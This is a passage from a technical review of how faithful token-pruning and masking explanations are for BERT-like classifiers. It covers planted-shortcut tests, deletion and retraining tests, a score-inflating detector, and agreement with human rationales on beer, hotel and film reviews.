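- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The training set consists of the original data plus 20% more examples. Each added example is a copy of a random text from the original data, with the special tokens inserted at random positions and the label set according to the rule. For the two shortcuts that need more than one token, some ordinary texts also contain one of the special tokens but keep their original label, so that the model can't rely on that token alone.

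They then checked that the model had learned the rule. On a test set where every label followed the shortcut, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7%. A model trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the remaining words did not help predict the label. The model trained with the shortcut also did almost as well on the original test data as the one trained without it, which suggests that it was otherwise still a normal classifier.

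An explanation method should rank the planted tokens first. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is one or two depending on the rule. They also measured how far down the ranking you have to go to find all the planted tokens. They tested a bidirectional LSTM (an older recurrent network) and BERT on short film reviews, long film reviews and comments labelled for toxicity.

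The length (L2 norm) of the gradient at each token worked very well for BERT, with precision of at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut and 0.87 on the worst. Averaging the gradient's components instead gave a precision between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative values cancelled. Success on simple rules didn't guarantee success on harder ones. For the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found the single planted token every time, but precision on long reviews fell to 0.35 when the token's effect depended on context.

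This matters for AdapLeR, which learns to imitate saliency scores computed as the length of the gradient times the embedding. Bastings and colleagues didn't test that measure. They tested the length of the gradient alone, which worked on BERT, and the signed sum of gradient times embedding, which didn't. Each result comes from one trained model, so we don't know how much it would vary between training runs.

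### A planted-shortcut test for pruners

Bastings and colleagues didn't test pruners or learned masks, and apparently no one has since applied their protocol to a model that drops tokens layer by layer. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) continues their work by planting actors' names in film reviews and tracing how a language model uses them, but it removes no tokens between layers. Arthanari, Chang and colleagues study learned token selection in *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026). They test it by masking input tokens and measuring the change in confidence, and they acknowledge that several rankings could pass this test. A planted shortcut would be a stricter test because we would know which one or two tokens must rank highest.

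The experiment would train Transkimmer, YOFO and AdapLeR on data with a planted shortcut, several times each from different random starts. It would also train a control copy of each on the original data. As in the original protocol, the models trained with the shortcut should score close to 100% on the shortcut test set, and the controls close to 50%. The experiment would also apply DiffMask to an ordinary BERT trained on the same data.

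We could then measure how often the planted token remains at each layer and compare that with the share of all tokens that remain. If YOFO keeps 13% of tokens, a random choice would keep the planted one 13% of the time. A pruner might keep "#0" because it is unusual, so we should also use the token-in-context rule to check that it keeps "#0" more often when the other special token makes it relevant.

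The setup would also test whether the drop layer shows when a token stopped mattering. For each example, we would force the model to drop the planted token after layer 1, then after layer 2, and so on, leaving the other tokens on their usual schedule. If the model drops the token too early, accuracy should be about 50%, and it should rise towards 100% once the necessary information has moved to other positions. We could compare the layer where accuracy rises with the layer where the pruner normally drops the token.

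*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* found that later attention heads attend to the planted names and change the output, so dropping a name early would probably harm that model's predictions. A model trained with pruning might move the information to other tokens sooner. If such a model reached 100% accuracy while dropping "#0" at layer 3, its final list of kept tokens would omit the only word that determined the label.

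Finally, the test could detect encoding. The labels on the shortcut test set have no connection to the ordinary words, because the texts were chosen at random. We could remove the planted tokens from the kept list and train a new classifier on the remaining ordinary words and their positions. If it predicts the label better than chance on new examples, the pruner must be encoding the label in its choice of words. For DiffMask, we should also score the two labels separately, since it could keep "#0" and indicate "#1" by keeping nothing.

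### From a small recurrent model to BERT

The counting experiment is strong evidence against explaining a model by searching for the smallest sufficient input. The method fails because of what it searches for, and the same failure appeared in the graph network and in BERT's answer about the Broncos. The experiment is much weaker evidence that DiffMask is faithful when applied to BERT, and it doesn't test joint pruners.

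Results on recurrent networks do not always hold for BERT, even when the data and the shortcut are the same. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the gradient by the input had a precision of 1.00 for single-token shortcuts in the LSTM on all three datasets, but only 0.29 to 0.59 in BERT. On the harder shortcuts, the length of the gradient had a precision of around 0.5 in the LSTM and at least 0.87 in BERT.

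The counting model also lacks the features that make BERT hard to explain. Its first step doesn't mix information between positions, so each hidden state describes one digit and the query. In BERT, each hidden state contains information from other words, and two occurrences of the same word have different states. A probe could use those differences to keep one occurrence and discard the other, which it could not do with the 8s.

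In *VISION DIFFMASK*, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to an image transformer and tested it on a counting task. The model counts the red patches in a three-by-three grid with 100% accuracy. They reason that it needs either all the red patches or all the others. In their example images, their method was the only one of four that consistently selected one of these two sets, but they give no score for this test.

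The task uses a real transformer, but it can't reveal hindsight bias. Every red patch affects the total, so no single patch preserves the answer by itself the way a single 8 could, and an exact search would probably pass too. If a small transformer were trained to say whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s, a single 8 could again preserve the answer, and the model would also mix information between positions, which the GRU experiment avoided.

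## Tests that delete tokens and watch the output

Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation for an ordinary sentiment classifier or question-answering model. Researchers can still remove the tokens that an explanation marks as unnecessary, rerun the model and see whether its output changes.

### DiffMask on two fine-tuned BERTs

De Cao and colleagues ran this test on two trained BERT models. The first had twelve layers and graded SST sentences on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. Its F1, a measure of how well the predicted grades match the correct ones, was 37.9% on the validation set. F1 was 38.3% when DiffMask masked 46.3% of the input tokens, and 38.9% when it masked 67.6% of the hidden states instead.

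The second model had 24 layers and answered questions from SQuAD by marking the answer in a passage. When DiffMask used hidden states from the higher layers to choose which tokens to mask, it masked more than 95% of them. The model still gave its original answer in over 90% of cases.

On SQuAD, De Cao and colleagues compared the masked model's answers with the original model's. On SST, they instead compared both sets of predictions with the correct grades, so the F1 scores there don't show how many sentences kept the original model's grade.

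DiffMask's training objective also penalizes large changes in the output, so the output should be preserved to some extent. The test shows that the probes can still select suitable tokens in sentences they weren't trained on.

The choices were fairly stable. Across five runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.05 for input tokens and 0.03 for hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1. A word that averages 0.80 would typically score between 0.75 and 0.85. This makes it unlikely that a high score is an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the method is right, because a rule that always dropped the first half of the sentence would have a standard deviation of zero.

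When BERT answered a SQuAD question wrongly, DiffMask still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model was still considering the correct answer. The smallest input sufficient for the model's prediction would not need to include those tokens.

### What an unchanged answer leaves open

An unchanged answer shows that the kept tokens are sufficient when DiffMask's learned vector replaces the others. Other selections might work equally well.

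Selections of tokens that are sufficient to preserve a model's confidence can be easy to find. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) tested random search, which tries many random selections and keeps the one that best preserves the model's confidence. Each method could typically run the model 1,000 times per explanation. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best random selections raised the model's confidence by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with the full text, while selections made by LIME lowered it by 20 points. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. It had an advantage because it directly optimized the score used to judge it, but it used no theory of which words mattered.

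DiffMask's limit on changes in the output is loose enough that the dropped tokens may also have influenced the original prediction. In a two-class model, masking could lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.62 without exceeding the limit for sentiment or changing the label.

De Cao and colleagues don't report how often random masks of the same size would preserve the answer. On SQuAD, random masks would probably do very badly. If 5% of the tokens remain, both words of a two-word answer survive in only about one in 400 random masks, and the model can hardly predict the answer without them. On SST, where more than half the sentence remains, a random mask might often leave enough words for the model to predict the same grade. The SQuAD result is therefore stronger evidence than the SST result that DiffMask finds tokens that matter.

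### Equal accuracy, different answers

Pruning papers usually report accuracy before and after pruning, but a pruned model can match the original's accuracy without working the same way. In the invented example below, brackets mark the word whose deletion would change each model's answer.

| Review | Correct label | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a warm little film | positive | positive (warm) | positive (warm) |
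| sharp writing, moving end | positive | positive (sharp) | positive (moving) |
| dull until the finale | negative | negative (dull) | positive (finale) |
| not funny at all | negative | positive (funny) | negative (not) |

Each model is right on three of the four reviews. They give the same answer on only two, and depend on the same word for only one of those.

With two classes, the accuracies $a$ and $b$ of two models limit how often they can agree:

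$$|a + b - 1| \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of inputs. But with five classes, two models that are each 38% accurate could disagree on every sentence, by being right on different sentences and making different mistakes on the rest. Li and colleagues pruned an image-reading model with hardly any change in accuracy, yet the pruned model disagreed with the original on some inputs.

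Even if the two models agreed on every input, they might rely on different words. Tropeano and colleagues studied a related question by removing up to 16 attention layers from language models with 32 or 36 layers, starting with the layers whose output was most similar to their input. They then used LIME and Kernel SHAP, another method that perturbs the input, to rank the tokens for each version of the model. In most combinations of model, dataset and method, removing more layers reduced the overlap between the top-ranked tokens of the pruned and original models.

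They also computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for 200 texts from each dataset. When LIME ranked the tokens for Qwen-3 8B on tweets, these scores behaved differently from accuracy.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.408 |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.173 | 0.290 |
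| 12 | 0.636 | 0.100 | 0.072 |

Accuracy stays within about three points, while comprehensiveness first rises by a third and then falls to less than half its original value. Tropeano and colleagues found fluctuations without matching changes in accuracy in 24 of 30 combinations on sentiment tasks, but in none of 30 on multiple-choice questions. They suspect that short answers, often a single token, make the scores more sensitive to noise.

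The changes don't all show that a model began to use different words, because both scores are differences in confidence. Tropeano and colleagues note that pruning often lowered average confidence, which tends to shrink both scores. Accuracy can also stay almost the same as a model is damaged further, if the model already gives the same answer to every sentence. That would explain why Llama-2 scored exactly 0.491 on a two-class sentiment dataset after losing 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers.

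These models had layers removed but kept all their tokens, so the numbers don't apply to token pruning. The results still show that comparing accuracies is a poor way to check whether compression has changed what a model relies on.

### Texts unlike anything in training

The most common objection to deletion tests is that the model's confidence may fall as much because the shortened text is odd as because a word is missing.

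Hase and colleagues think this version of the objection is too weak. They argue that for a given trained model, there is no doubt about what caused the fall, because only the input changed. The difficulty is in interpreting the fall. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

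They give the example of a BERT trained to classify single words by sentiment. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with BERT's mask token and compares the two outputs. Every comparison then uses the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the sentiment training. The measured importance of "terrible" would therefore depend partly on an output that the model had no data to learn.

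They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, with ten random seeds each on SNLI and on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and removed the same ones in five different ways. Blocking attention to the tokens or replacing them with the mask token hurt accuracy least. Setting their vectors to zero left BERT's accuracy on SST-2 up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token. Since the missing words were the same, the gap must come from the method of removal.

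Hase and colleagues address this by including such inputs in training. Each batch contains the ordinary texts and a copy of each that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between methods of removal. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

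The new training also changed which explanations looked best. The table shows sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always keeps the prediction the same.

| Method | Ordinary model | Model trained on texts with missing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors scores better than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the other model. Scores are generally better on ordinary models, which Hase and colleagues attribute to the fact that the inputs are odd, making it easier to find selections that push confidence to one extreme or the other.

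The difference may also arise because a model trained on fragments learns to predict from whatever words remain, and so relies less on any single word. That would lower comprehensiveness even if the test measured it perfectly. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. We can't tell from these scores how much of the fall comes from a fairer test and how much from a change in how the model works.

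### Models trained to accept masks

Madsen and colleagues develop this remedy further and call the result a faithfulness-measurable model. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. The model therefore learns to handle texts with any share of their tokens masked, from none to all.

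They tested RoBERTa on 16 datasets with five seeds each. Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce performance on intact texts, but it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to learn two synthetic tasks. They also tested texts with every token masked. Such texts reveal only their length, so a model should do at least as well on them as it would by always predicting the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning reached this baseline, but those with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

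Madsen and colleagues then checked whether the masked inputs were still unusual for the model. They recorded the model's internal vectors on randomly masked validation texts and tested whether the vectors for new texts, masked according to an explanation, came from the same distribution. The test often found a difference for ordinary models, but almost never for models with masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets when every token was masked. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the masked texts are normal for the model.

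With such a model, they could measure how well different methods rank tokens. They masked the most important tenth of the tokens, ranked the rest again, masked the next tenth, and continued until nothing remained. They compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. On SST-2, ranking tokens by the length of the gradient gave an average gap of about 12 points over all masking levels, while a search for the most damaging masking order gave 56. One version of gradient times input scored −4, worse than random. The search had an advantage because it optimizes roughly what the test measures.

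This answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs well, but only for models trained this way. Someone with an ordinary BERT would have to fine-tune it again and would then be testing a different model. The remedy is more practical for token pruning, which usually involves retraining anyway. One could add randomly masked texts to the training of Transkimmer or YOFO and then test the same model that makes the predictions.

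### Better scores without better explanations

Even if the inputs were not a problem, the scores might not measure the quality of the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a way to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores while keeping the explanations and almost all of the predictions the same.

The method puts a second BERT, the case detector, in front of the original model. The detector learns to classify each input as a complete text, the tokens of an explanation, or a text with the explanation removed. It passes complete texts to the original model. The system gives "positive" a probability of 1 if the input is only an explanation for "positive", and 0 if the input is a text with such an explanation removed.

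On movie reviews, with the most attended tenth of the tokens as the explanation, adding the detector raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, while F1 stayed at 92.4%. Comprehensiveness also rose when the tokens were chosen at random. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, it went from 0.10 to 0.75 for random tokens, well above the 0.31 that LIME achieved without the detector. (The random-token figures here are from MultiRC because the paper prints identical ones for two other datasets, which may be a copying error.)

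The definitions of the two scores show why this is possible. Since low sufficiency is good, we can subtract it from comprehensiveness to get one combined score:

$$\big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\big] - \big[m(x)_j - m(r)_j\big] = m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

The model's confidence on the full text, $m(x)_j$, cancels out, so for a given prediction and explanation, the combined score depends only on how the model treats the two fragments. A system that treats fragments differently from complete texts can therefore score close to the maximum of 1, regardless of how it processes the texts people give it. On the movie reviews, the detector raised the average combined score from 0.14 to 0.78.

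One can reply that nobody would build such a detector by accident. If we compare two explanations of the same prediction from one ordinary model, neither can benefit from a detector the model doesn't have, so the scores are still useful for comparing them.

Comparing pruners is harder, because each one comes with its own trained network. If missing words change one network's predictions more than another's, the first could get a higher comprehensiveness score even if both kept the same tokens. A random baseline for each network would reveal this, since random deletions would also change the first network's predictions more. The baseline would not catch every way of inflating the score, though. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each explanation method, and a detector trained only on LIME's selections might respond to those but not to random ones.

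### Deleting what the pruner dropped

These tests mostly examine explanations of ordinary models. Testing whether a pruner's kept tokens explain a prediction would require deleting the dropped tokens from the input and running both the original and pruned models on the rest. DiffMask's experiments do part of this by masking inputs and rerunning the original model, but they include no pruned model and no random masks.

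For each text, the test would first record both models' answers and the tokens the pruner keeps. It would then rerun both models with attention to the dropped tokens blocked from the first layer on, which keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. The pruned model might drop more tokens if it chose again on the shortened text, so the test should force it to reuse its original selection. Its two runs would then differ only in whether the dropped tokens could influence the others before they were removed.

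The two-layer "not good" model, whose pruner kept only "good", would fail this test because deleting "not" from the input changes the answer. If we keep one of the two words at random, the answer stays the same half the time, when the word kept is "not". The pruner's choice therefore does worse than a random one, even though pruning itself didn't change the prediction.

The random selections must contain as many tokens as the pruner's. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify the problem of unequal sizes in a newer deletion test used with Llama and Mistral models, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score. An explanation with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 keeps two of four tokens on average, so it may beat one that keeps a single token because more of the text remains.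 Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. Squaring the four scores above reduces the expected number from 2.0 to 1.3.

A pruner returns a definite list of tokens, so it is easy to draw random selections of the same size. With perhaps 100 selections per text, the 1,101 validation sentences of SST would require about 220,000 runs for the two models together, a modest amount of computation for models as small as BERT.

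Random selections may be too easy to beat, because they contain many words like "the". A second control could remove common function words first and choose randomly from the rest. If the pruner does no better than this, it may have learned little more than a list of unimportant words. YOFO's training favours unbroken phrases, so its controls should also be unbroken phrases of the same length.

Some pruners keep no words by the last layer, as Transkimmer did in the review about thrills and humor. Deleting every dropped word would then leave the same input for every review. The test would therefore have to use the words kept at each layer, which would also show how the result changes with depth.

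In the table, "survives" means a model keeps its original answer more often than it does with random selections of the same size.

| Original model's answer | Pruned model's answer | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | The kept words are sufficient for both models |
| Doesn't survive | Survives | The kept words are sufficient only for the pruned model |
| Survives | Doesn't survive | The pruned model relied on dropped words in its early layers, though the original can manage without them |
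| Doesn't survive | Doesn't survive | The kept words are no better than random ones for either model |

The last two results could also mean that a model handles missing tokens poorly. Repeating the test on versions of the model trained with random masks would help check this, although those versions might rely on different words. The results could also arise because deleting tokens redirects attention to the remaining ones. Huang and Chan therefore also run a version of their test that keeps the attention weights from the full text, so that mainly the content of the missing words changes.

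The test should also delete the kept words and leave the dropped ones. If the model gives the same answer from the dropped words alone, the kept words were sufficient but not necessary, and they are only one of several possible grounds for the prediction. A pruner that encodes the answer in words like "terrible" could pass the test in both models, so neither deletion would reveal the encoding.

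## Comparison with human annotations and retraining on kept tokens

Jiang et al. and Modarressi et al. both present their pruners' kept tokens as rationales. They compared the kept tokens with words that people had marked as evidence, and they trained new models on selected tokens alone. Neither group deleted the dropped tokens from the input and reran the pruned model.

### Agreement on beer reviews

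The beer reviews have separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate. For each aspect, Jiang and colleagues trained YOFO to predict whether the rating was high or low, using only the ratings. They compared the tokens it kept with the tokens people had marked in 994 test reviews. Precision is the share of kept tokens that people had marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that YOFO kept, and F1 combines the two.

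| Aspect | Tokens kept | Precision | Recall | YOFO F1 | DR F1 | BERT-RNP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 18.1% | 91.3 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 84.5 | 82.8 |
| Aroma | 15.4% | 94.3 | 87.9 | 91.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Palate | 13.2% | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 63.8 |

DR and BERT-RNP both use one network to select words and another to predict from them. DR was the best earlier method, but its figures come from its own paper and it isn't built on BERT. BERT-RNP is a fairer comparison because it uses BERT, and YOFO's lead over it is larger. The precision and recall figures imply that people marked about 13% to 19% of the tokens. A random selection of the same size would therefore have an F1 of about 13 to 19, far below YOFO's.

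The test set consists almost entirely of positive reviews, with 848 positive and 29 negative for aroma, and 785 positive and 20 negative for palate. A model that always answered "positive" would be right about 97% of the time on both, while YOFO's accuracy was 86.8% for aroma and 88.4% for palate. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement almost exclusively on positive reviews, and we can learn very little from them about which words YOFO keeps when a beer gets a bad rating.

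### How length and phrasing raise the score

We can also write F1 in terms of the number of tokens:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{tokens both kept and marked}}{\text{tokens kept} + \text{tokens marked}}$$

A method that keeps too few or too many tokens can't reach an F1 of 100, however well it chooses them. Jiang and colleagues set the quota in this experiment close to the share of tokens that people had marked, then set it lower in a second experiment. There, YOFO kept 13.1% of the tokens for appearance, where people had marked about 19%, so the highest possible F1 was about 82. Precision rose to 97.1, meaning that a larger share of the kept tokens matched people's choices, but F1 fell ten points to 79.2 because YOFO kept fewer tokens.

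Someone with no annotated reviews wouldn't know which quota to set, so the annotations influenced the experiment even though YOFO never trained on them. Jiang and colleagues also chose the weights of the quota and the contiguity penalty by a search, and they don't state which score the search optimized. But they always used the model from the last pass through the data, so they weren't picking the pass with the best F1.

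The contiguity penalty, by contrast, helps because people tend to mark phrases. Suppose someone marks "but the two leads shine" in the invented film review. A pruner that keeps only "leads shine" has perfect precision but 40% recall, so its F1 is 57. If the penalty makes it keep the other three words, F1 rises to 100, even if those words contributed nothing to the prediction.

Agreement also depends heavily on when YOFO drops tokens. Different schedules produced the low and high F1 scores already described, though the models' validation accuracies differed by less than three points.

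### Hotels, correlated ratings and a bad start

On hotel reviews, YOFO's F1 was 58.0 for location, 57.9 for service and 52.1 for cleanliness, compared with 57.0, 47.2 and 41.8 for DR. The 200 test reviews are almost evenly split between positive and negative, so accuracy is more informative here than on the beer reviews. YOFO's accuracy was at least 98% on every aspect. For cleanliness, it classified every review correctly, but people had marked only half of the tokens it kept.

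Jiang and colleagues attribute the low agreement largely to inconsistent annotations. In one review, the annotators marked "good location" but not a remark that the hotel is close to Potsdam. YOFO kept that remark, which is also a reason to like the location. In a complaint about cleanliness, the annotators marked the concluding sentences, while YOFO also kept specific details. These criticisms of the annotations are fair, but if we excuse disagreement whenever the model's choice looks sensible, and count agreement as a success, the comparison can hardly count against the method. We also still don't know whether the model used the remark about Potsdam.

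Another experiment used beer reviews in which the ratings for different aspects are strongly correlated. The earlier results come from a version of the data in which this correlation is weaker. The table shows YOFO's F1 at three quotas. The scores in brackets are for MGR, an earlier method that trains several selectors together.

| Quota | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.4 (65.0) | 77.5 (62.8) | 67.4 (61.1) |
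| 20% | 82.2 (79.8) | 85.2 (71.9) | 56.0 (57.3) |
| 30% | 75.9 (71.1) | 66.8 (60.1) | 46.9 (38.7) |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that YOFO is less affected by spurious correlations because its predictions don't depend directly on its rationales. I think the same fact undermines the conclusion. A model trained on these ratings could predict palate partly from praise of the aroma, pass that information to CLS in the first nine layers, and then keep only the words about palate. The kept tokens would then omit words the prediction relied on. A faithful rationale would include those words and get a lower F1. A more informative test would be to delete the sentences about aroma from the input and check whether the palate prediction changes.

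YOFO also performed well when Jiang and colleagues first trained it on opening sentences, which causes interlocking in two-network designs. After the longest such training, its F1 was 89.7 for aroma and 78.6 for palate. The standard two-network method fell to 11.0 and 0.6, and DR scored 76.8 and 61.0. However, Jiang and colleagues matched the number of training updates, not passes through the data. If they used their usual batches of 64 reviews, YOFO made fewer than three passes over the opening sentences, while the other methods made 20.

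### AdapLeR on marked film reviews

Modarressi and colleagues compared AdapLeR with human annotations of ERASER's film reviews. They scored every word at each layer with AdapLeR's trained predictors. They also fine-tuned an ordinary BERT and scored the words by its raw attention, attention rollout and saliency.

One of the two measures was average precision, which depends on how high a method ranks the words people marked. If a review has two marked words and a method ranks them first and fourth, its precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. Saliency had the highest average precision throughout. AdapLeR, which learns to imitate saliency, agreed less well with the human annotations than saliency did.

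The other measure was the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked words that a method selects. AdapLeR did much better than the alternatives in most layers, though attention was about as good by the last layer. A method can get a low false-positive rate just by selecting few words. Suppose a review has 100 words, 20 of them marked. One method selects five words, two of them marked, and another selects 30, 15 of them marked. The first has a false-positive rate of 4% and the second 19%, but the second finds far more of the marked words, and 50% of its selections are marked, compared with 40% for the first.

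AdapLeR may benefit from this. Modarressi and colleagues counted a word as selected if its score exceeded the average, which is $1/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. AdapLeR can give extra weight to CLS, which leaves fewer words above that threshold.

### Whether agreement is evidence of faithfulness

Annotators judge the review, not the model, so agreement with them directly measures only plausibility. If a model based its rating on the bottling date, a faithful rationale would be the date, and its F1 against the human annotations would be near zero.

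Still, such high agreement needs an explanation, because YOFO never trained on the annotations. The quota determines how many tokens to keep, and the contiguity penalty favours unbroken phrases, but neither favours words about aroma over words about palate. The models for the three aspects have the same design and learn from the same kind of text, but each learns to predict a different rating and keeps mostly the words about its own aspect. Training on the ratings must have made those words stand out in the hidden states, which would be odd if the model did not use them in its predictions.

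I find this argument convincing as far as it goes. It supports the general claim that the model has learned which passages matter for a rating. It supports much less strongly the claim that the kept words explain a particular prediction, because YOFO often kept the "right" words and still gave the wrong answer. For aroma, it misclassified 13.2% of the test reviews, yet its precision was 94.3. Suppose each review counts equally and precision was perfect on all the reviews it classified correctly. Precision on the others must then have averaged at least

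$$\frac{94.3 - 86.8}{13.2} \approx 57\%$$

One possibility in such cases is that the model used the right words but made the wrong prediction from them. Jiang and colleagues show a review with a positive palate label in which the reviewer calls the beer "too sharp for my taste" but later says something more favourable. YOFO kept part of the marked passage and predicted a negative rating. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to YOFO failing to capture the later, favourable part. If so, the kept words explain the mistake well, and better than a list that simply matched the correct label would.

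Alternatively, the model may keep words because they are about aroma, while the prediction from CLS depends on something else. The kept words would then show the topic of the prediction but not the reason for it. F1 is the same in both cases. Changing the kept words in the misclassified reviews, for instance by replacing "sharp" with "smooth", and checking whether YOFO's prediction changes could help distinguish them.

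An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that faithfulness and agreement with people can differ widely. When YOFO drops tokens immediately after the embeddings, before any attention, the kept words come closest to being everything the prediction is based on, but agreement with people was exceptionally low. In their example review, the model kept general praise such as "delicious" and "beauty" even though the aspect was appearance.

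### Training a new model on selected words

In a second test, which needs no annotators, Jiang and colleagues extracted YOFO's rationales for appearance from the training and validation reviews, trained a new BERT on the training rationales alone, and tested it on the validation rationales. It reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for a BERT trained and tested on the full text and 75.9% for always guessing the more common label. The kept tokens alone therefore gave about three quarters of the full text's improvement over guessing.

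This test avoids the problem of context mixing, because the new BERT processes only the kept words. But always guessing the common label is a weak baseline. Reviewers who like a beer's appearance often praise the rest of it too, so a random phrase of the same length might also beat that baseline. Without testing random phrases, we can't tell how much of the 86.8% is due to YOFO's selection.

Modarressi and colleagues trained new models in a similar way on film reviews and on MultiRC. For each text, they selected the same number of words as people had marked, using either saliency or attention rollout from a BERT fine-tuned on full texts. The table gives the accuracy of the new models.

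| Words available to the new model | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 93.3% | 67.7% |
| Words marked by people | 96.7% | 76.6% |
| Words with the highest saliency | 92.3% | 66.4% |
| Words with the most attention from all tokens | 78.5% | 62.9% |
| Words with the most attention from CLS | 70.3% | 63.7% |

On film reviews, saliency was clearly better than attention at identifying words a new model could use. The difference was much smaller on MultiRC, and neither comparison included random words. More importantly, the experiment compares signals that one could use to build a pruner, but doesn't test AdapLeR, the pruner Modarressi and colleagues built, which only approximates saliency. The 92.3% is a reason to try saliency as a training signal, but we would need a separate experiment to measure how much information is in the words AdapLeR keeps.

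Modarressi and colleagues treat people's markings as an upper bound on how well any method could select words. On MultiRC, the marked words alone beat the full text by 8.9 points. Since the markings add no words to the text, the improvement must come from removing distractions or from the selection itself. People who mark evidence for the correct answer already know that answer, so their selection can reveal it. In the invented film review, marking "shine" and leaving out "thin" reveals that the review is positive. Human selection therefore has the same encoding problem, which makes the markings a questionable standard for how important each word was to a model.

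### What retraining measures

Retraining became a common test because deleting features without retraining can be misleading. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the features that an explanation ranks highest from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how far accuracy falls. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the original model was 76.68% accurate. When a random 90% of each image's pixels were replaced with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A model trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

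A drawback of retraining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test then involves a different model. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, concludes that retraining indicates how well an explanation finds the key features of the dataset, whereas deletion without retraining measures the particular model.

The difference matters whenever a text contains more than one clue. Suppose every positive film review contains both "superb" and "moving", no negative one contains either, and the original model uses only "superb". The rationale "moving" would be wrong about this model, but it would pass the kind of test that Jiang and colleagues ran, because a new model trained on "moving" alone would be right every time. ROAR would reject the faithful rationale, "superb", because a new model trained without that word would learn to use "moving" and accuracy wouldn't fall.

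Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with the second mistake by repeating the process. They mask the most important tenth of the tokens, train a new model, compute the importance of the remaining tokens for that model, and mask the next tenth. Once "superb" is masked, a faithful method should pick out "moving", and accuracy should fall when that is masked too. On an artificial dataset with four interchangeable informative features out of 16, this version matched the ideal order of removal, while the original ROAR didn't. But the repetition doesn't show which of the two words the first model used, because each round measures importance for a newly trained model.

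Madsen and colleagues applied the test to four methods of scoring importance on eight datasets, with an older recurrent network and with RoBERTa. No method was consistently best, and faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Modarressi and colleagues' ranking of saliency above attention may therefore not hold for other tasks. In their later work on masked fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues add that retraining also leaks the correct label.

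Pruners raise a further difficulty for ROAR. Hooker and colleagues warn that if a model ignores some inputs by design, one must mask those inputs before retraining, or the new model may start to use them. For a pruner, that requires knowing which words it ignored, and the list of dropped tokens doesn't show this.

Keeping the top features, as Jiang and colleagues did, is also an easier test than removing them. Hooker and colleagues tried both and found that keeping was far worse at separating good methods from bad. The two tests can rank methods in opposite orders. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for two of the methods they tested and a random ranking. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

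| Ranking of pixels | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| VarGrad | 53.4% | 10.4% |

VarGrad is worse than random at choosing pixels to keep and among the best at choosing pixels to remove. Integrated gradients is the reverse.

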